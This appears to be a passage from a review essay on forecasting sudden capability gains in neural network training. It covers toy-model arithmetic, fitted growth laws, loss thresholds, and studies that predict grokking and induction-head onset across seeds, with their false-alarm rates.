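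Shifting runs to line up their onsets adds some artificial steepness, as it did in Smith and Ell's human learning curves. It also assumes that runs differ only in when the change starts. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, found cases where this assumption fails. They tracked statistics of the weights across many seeds and fitted a model in which training moves between a small number of hidden states. Some runs passed through extra "detour" states that slowed them down, so lining up the onsets would not make those runs match the others.

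## Whether hidden progress makes sudden gains predictable

Nanda and colleagues hoped that progress measures would help researchers predict sudden gains as well as explain them. The argument is that if the mechanism behind a skill grows continuously, researchers who measure that growth should be able to predict the jump.

A researcher might want to forecast whether a skill will appear in a given training run, when it will appear, or which skills further training will bring. Measuring hidden progress could help with one of these forecasts but not the others.

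### Progress towards a jump that never comes

A network that fits its training data but fails on new data may be about to grok, or it may never generalize. Xu (2026) points out in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that training loss and accuracy look the same in both cases. An internal measure can tell them apart only if it behaves differently in networks that never generalize.

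In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested forecasting rules on 466 grokking runs. In one group of tasks, some networks had built the right internal structure, but something else kept them from generalizing. These networks showed more signs of progress than the successful networks did before their jumps, so no rule could predict the jumps in the successful runs while keeping false alarms to 5% of the other runs.

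A rising progress measure is therefore weak evidence that a jump will happen at all. Predicting when it will happen requires even more information.

### From continuity to a date

The step from "progress is continuous" to "the jump has a predictable date" depends on four premises:

- Researchers know which quantity to measure before the jump.
- They know how that quantity grows.
- They know the value at which the network's behaviour changes.
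- Chance, including the random seed, has little effect on the date.

The toy network with three equal weights satisfies all of them. Each weight w starts at 0.01, the target output is 1, and 1/w falls by one per unit of time until w gets close to 1. A researcher who measures w = 0.02 at t = 50 gets 1/w = 50 and predicts that w will reach 1 after another 49 units, at t = 99. Most of the drop in squared error happens between t = 97.4 and t = 99.5.

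Even in this best case, the prediction is sensitive to measurement error. If the researcher measures w 10% too high, the predicted remaining time is 9% too short, and if the researcher measures w 10% too low, the predicted remaining time is 11% too long. At t = 50, either error moves the predicted time of the fall by about five units, more than twice as long as the fall takes. At t = 90, the same error moves it by only about one unit.

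These figures assume that the researcher knows how fast 1/w falls. Otherwise, the researcher has to estimate the rate from two measurements, say at t = 40 and t = 50, where the true values of 1/w are 60 and 50. If the first measurement of w is 10% too low and the second 10% too high, the forecast is that the jump will come in 21 more units instead of 49. With the errors reversed, 1/w seems to be rising, and the forecast is that the jump will never come.

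Choosing the wrong growth law is even worse. The table shows when each law predicts the weight will reach 1, given perfect measurements of the weight and its current growth rate.

| Assumed growth rate of the weight | Date forecast at t = 50 | Date forecast at t = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (a straight line) | 2,500 | 180 |
| Proportional to w (exponential) | 246 | 113 |
| Proportional to w² (the true law) | 99 | 99 |
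| Proportional to w³ | 75 | 95 |

The weight grows smoothly throughout, but extrapolating it in a straight line from t = 50 puts the jump about 50 times too far in the future.

The threshold matters much less here. Assuming that behaviour changes at w = 0.5 instead of 1 would move the forecast by only one unit of time, because the weight grows from 0.5 to 1 so quickly. For a quantity that grows at a constant rate, doubling the threshold would roughly double the wait.

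### Finding the quantity in advance

Researchers can't compute restricted loss halfway through a first training run, because it depends on the finished network's key frequencies. Barez and colleagues say that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is similarly retrospective. They argue that researchers need to test such signals on outcomes they haven't yet seen before anyone relies on them.

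A signal that predicts sudden gains on some tasks can fail to predict them on others. Xu tracked how strongly a network's movement through weight space concentrates along a single direction. This concentration weakened before grokking in modular arithmetic and a bracket-counting task, but only after grokking in SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions.

Howe reports that one measure, which required no knowledge of the right answers, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. On new runs it raised false alarms, and it turned out to be detecting mainly the experimenter's changes to the training method.

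A measure that often changes before a skill appears can also be a poor predictor of that skill. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* reports that a measure of the dimensions in use inside the network changed before the skill appeared in every hard task, at every model size tested. But a measure that changed early in every run, whether or not the model learned the skill, would produce the same result.

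### Growth laws fitted to real runs

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) comes close to applying the toy method to real networks. It tracks the *spectral entropy*, which falls as a network's internal structure concentrates in fewer directions, and fits the formula

remaining time ∝ (entropy − critical entropy)^1.65

Halving the gap therefore cuts the remaining time to about a third. The formula explains about half of the variation in remaining time. Its median error is 21%, with a 95% range of roughly 6,000 steps either way. The paper recommends treating the results as probabilities.

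It also reports an average warning of about 12,000 steps, or half the training budget. But it counts the warning from the first step at which the forecast came within 20% of the correct step, and someone following the run live would not know when that happened.

Xu's main signal is the *commutator defect*, which measures how much the network's weights depend on the order of two training batches. It rises when the loss surface becomes strongly curved. In SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and the defect rose beforehand in 11 of them. These counts give a hit rate but no false-alarm rate, because they cover only runs that grokked. Xu also fitted a formula for the warning time:

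warning time = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

This formula describes past runs well, but it makes a poor forecasting rule. Since the exponent is above 1, the formula eventually gives a warning longer than the whole run, which is impossible. With these constants, that happens for grokking times above about 39,000 steps, and the slowest SCAN run took about 115,000. Below that point the formula is ambiguous, because a defect that rises at step 2,000 fits grokking at either about step 8,000 or about step 24,000. Knowing the learning rate would help choose between them, but then much of the forecast would come from the learning rate.

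### Thresholds

Nanda and colleagues say they lack "a general notion of criticality" that would predict when the test loss will fall. They could see the rotation mechanism growing but knew of no value at which it had to take over.

Sudden gains are hard to predict partly because a language model's internal representations can contain information before its output layer can express it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) separates the two and finds that they can develop at different times, with the largest lag early in training. In Pythia, the output layer changes most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, close to when induction heads form. A skill that appears then may have been present internally before the output layer could express it. The paper tested only choices between two tokens, so it doesn't show how long the lag is for open-ended skills.

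Finding a threshold in the training loss doesn't require looking inside the network. Du and colleagues found that performance on four benchmarks started to improve at a loss of about 2.2, whatever the model's size. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models of different sizes also acquired each of two recall abilities at about the same loss, around 0.065 for one and slightly above 0.1 for the other. Once a small model has crossed such a threshold, a developer can estimate when a larger one will.

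This forecast is only partial, because someone has to find the threshold first. Du and colleagues stress that extrapolating from models whose loss is still above the threshold would not reveal it. Late in training, the loss also falls so slowly that a small error in the threshold can noticeably shift the predicted step. If the loss is proportional to t^(−0.1), where t is the training step, misjudging a threshold of 2.2 by 0.05 moves the predicted step by 20–25%.

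### Chance before a run and during it

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* uses the batch size, the context length and how often pairs of tokens repeat in the data to predict, before training starts, when induction heads will form. With larger batches and longer contexts, they form after fewer steps but more tokens. The prediction is the same for every random seed.

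The skills that Baherwani and colleagues studied appeared at such different steps across seeds that a developer about to start such a run can give only a probability that a skill will have appeared by a certain step. Some smaller models never learned to repeat a string, while all ten runs at 160 million weights and at 410 million did.

The random seed can change when the jump happens, but the timing can still be predictable once training is under way. In the toy network, halving the starting weight from 0.01 to 0.005 delays the jump from about t = 100 to about t = 200, and one accurate measurement of the weight is enough to tell the two cases apart.

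Some sudden gains may stay unpredictable until they happen. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, trained small transformers to predict a token equal to the sum, modulo 64, of the tokens at several fixed earlier positions. The easiest versions of the task took almost the same time to learn in every run. In the two hardest, the waiting times were close to *memoryless*, meaning that a network that had already trained for a long time without success was no more likely to succeed soon than one that had just started. If the average memoryless wait is 10,000 steps, 90% of waits last between about 500 and 30,000 steps, and knowing how long a network has already trained doesn't narrow that range for the time remaining.

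### Forecasting induction heads seed by seed

Howe tested whether internal measurements can predict the differences between seeds. He trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. Each model learned to copy from earlier repetitions at some point between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

The forecasting rule is based on *previous-token heads*, which attend to the token just before the current one. Earlier work on finished networks had already shown that induction heads need their output. When the score for this attention pattern reaches 0.10, the rule predicts that copying will appear 975 steps later, give or take 150. This warning period is about 15% of the training time up to that point. The 30 networks reached 0.10 in almost exactly the same order as they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match).

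The prediction window is 300 steps wide, while the 30 onsets were spread over 1,750 steps, so looking inside the network cut the uncertainty about sixfold. A rule based on the training loss ranked the networks equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps because it responded to the drop as it happened. A measure can therefore correlate highly with the onset and still give almost no warning.

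Howe then recorded the rule in a public code repository and trained new networks to test it. All ten onsets fell inside the predicted windows for a wider model with fewer repetitions, and nine of ten did for a different artificial language. The rule predicted no onsets in the six networks that Howe had prevented from learning to copy.

Howe also tried to make the rule fail by building a language in which attending to the previous token is useful for a different reason, so the heads should form even in networks that can't learn to copy. The rule raised false alarms in all ten such networks. He had also set a stricter rule in advance, which additionally required early signs of copying at the same measurement. It raised no false alarms.

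The prediction of 975 steps did not survive a change in the training recipe. Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the gap more than twice as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the signal usually appeared at about 84% of the time to the onset, and replaced the fixed gap with a ratio:

onset = between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the signal

In a further test at a new learning rate, all five onsets fell within this range. But if the signal comes at step 5,500, the onset could be anywhere from about step 6,100 to 7,500, nearly as wide a range as the original 30 seeds covered. The ratio is more useful when a developer changes the learning rate and has no earlier runs to compare with.

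The work is a preprint by a single researcher on one skill in very small networks, and no outside body registered the predictions. Still, it is good evidence that researchers can predict when a skill will appear in a particular training run if they already know what has to form first.

### Forecasting grokking from individual answers

Howe's rule depends on knowing the precursor. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, used a measure that doesn't require knowing the mechanism. They trained transformers on modular addition and recorded the log-probability of the correct answer for each of 100 fixed training examples. They kept 19 points of this distribution, because an average would discard the differences between examples, and fitted a simple linear model to how those points changed over a short window of training. The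 method raises an alarm when the linear model's error is more than ten times its usual level in two consecutive windows.

They set this threshold by rule of thumb and tested it on new seeds. Four of the five networks that grokked triggered an alarm, a median of 1,068 steps beforehand (the uncertainty range for the median is 142 to 2,426), but so did six of the twelve that didn't grok. Of the networks that triggered an alarm, 40% grokked, only slightly more than the 29% among all the networks tested.

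| Test | Networks with the skill that gave a warning | False alarms | Median warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howe, wider model | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 1,012 |
| Howe, new language | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 988 |
| Howe, language built to cause false alarms, stricter rule | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1,900 |
| Wang and colleagues, new seeds | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Wang and colleagues, earlier seeds | none | none | – |

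On an earlier set of seeds, the same threshold raised almost no alarms and caught none of the networks that grokked. Lowering it to five times the usual error caught all five networks that grokked in the new set but gave false alarms in 11 of the 12 others. Wang and colleagues present their measure as a way to pick out periods worth inspecting and don't claim it is a general predictor.

How much false alarms matter depends on what developers do in response. Barez and colleagues describe work by Biderman and colleagues on forecasting which training passages a language model will memorize. In that setting, a missed passage leads to training a full model that leaks it, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms to catch every case. False alarms would matter more to a developer who stops an expensive run at each one.

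### A test on public language models

Dong also used previous-token heads to forecast when induction heads would form in models that other people had trained. He estimated the ratio between the times when the two kinds of head form from five Pythia models, fixed it at 1.241, and applied it to six more models. All six forecasts were within 25% of the measured time, with a median error of 5%. Forecasts from a single attention score at step 512, before any of the models could copy, had a median error of 12.8%. Forecasts from 200 randomly chosen heads were no better than guessing.

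Dong presents this as a counterexample to Baherwani and colleagues' claim that the timing is random, but it doesn't test that claim, because Dong used one training run per model, while Baherwani and colleagues compared runs with different seeds. Howe found that five Pythia models trained with the same batch size and context length all acquired induction at the same point, as far as the saved checkpoints could show. For models like these, always predicting the same point in training would also work well.

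The dates are also uncertain. Howe's measurements place the change between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, and Dong estimated the exact date by interpolating between checkpoints. Guessing step 700 for every model would be off by at most about 37%. The test therefore supports a roughly constant ratio between the two dates but gives little evidence that differences between runs can be predicted.

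### Forecasting which skill

All of these forecasts are for a skill chosen in advance. That is a serious limitation if, as Barak argues in his Windows on Theory post, researchers often can't divide a task into steps until they have solved it. He adds that even if they could exactly predict the loss of a model trained with N operations, they might not know which tasks it could solve that a model trained with N/10 operations couldn't.

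Researchers have made some progress in predicting gains on tasks they can list. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* finds that models with 410 million to 13 billion weights acquire skills in a fairly consistent order, even across model families trained on different data. It also predicts how performance on a combined task will develop, without testing the model on that task, by measuring how similar the model's internal representation of it is to those of other tasks. A developer could use the order to notice when a model acquires a skill earlier than expected.

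Barez and colleagues describe another method, in which Snell and colleagues fine-tune small models on a task and measure how much earlier the skill appears as the models get more examples. From this, Snell and colleagues predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation will have the skill. Both methods need someone to think of the task first, so neither addresses Barak's concern about tasks that nobody has thought to test.

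### Sudden changes that can be foreseen

A change can be predictable even if it is truly sudden. When a network replaces one mechanism with another over a short span, the replacement may have a known cause or precursor.

Dong mixed passages of repeated tokens into ordinary training text and varied their share. A 70-million-weight model did not acquire the target skill in any of 12 runs with a share of 26% or less, but it did in four of five runs at 28%. By raising the share during training, he could make a previously flat skill start to appear at a step he chose. Someone who knew the threshold and the planned data mix could forecast the jump without seeing any gradual growth inside the network.

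Gibson and colleagues studied the competition between memorization and induction heads. Near the boundary between the two outcomes, small early differences grow until one circuit dominates, so measuring which circuit is ahead might predict the outcome long before it appears in the loss.

Howe points out that induction heads have a known precursor, but most of the capabilities that worry developers do not. He adds that the developer of a very large model usually has only one training run and no comparison networks in which the skill is blocked, so it could not measure how often a warning based on a precursor would be false.
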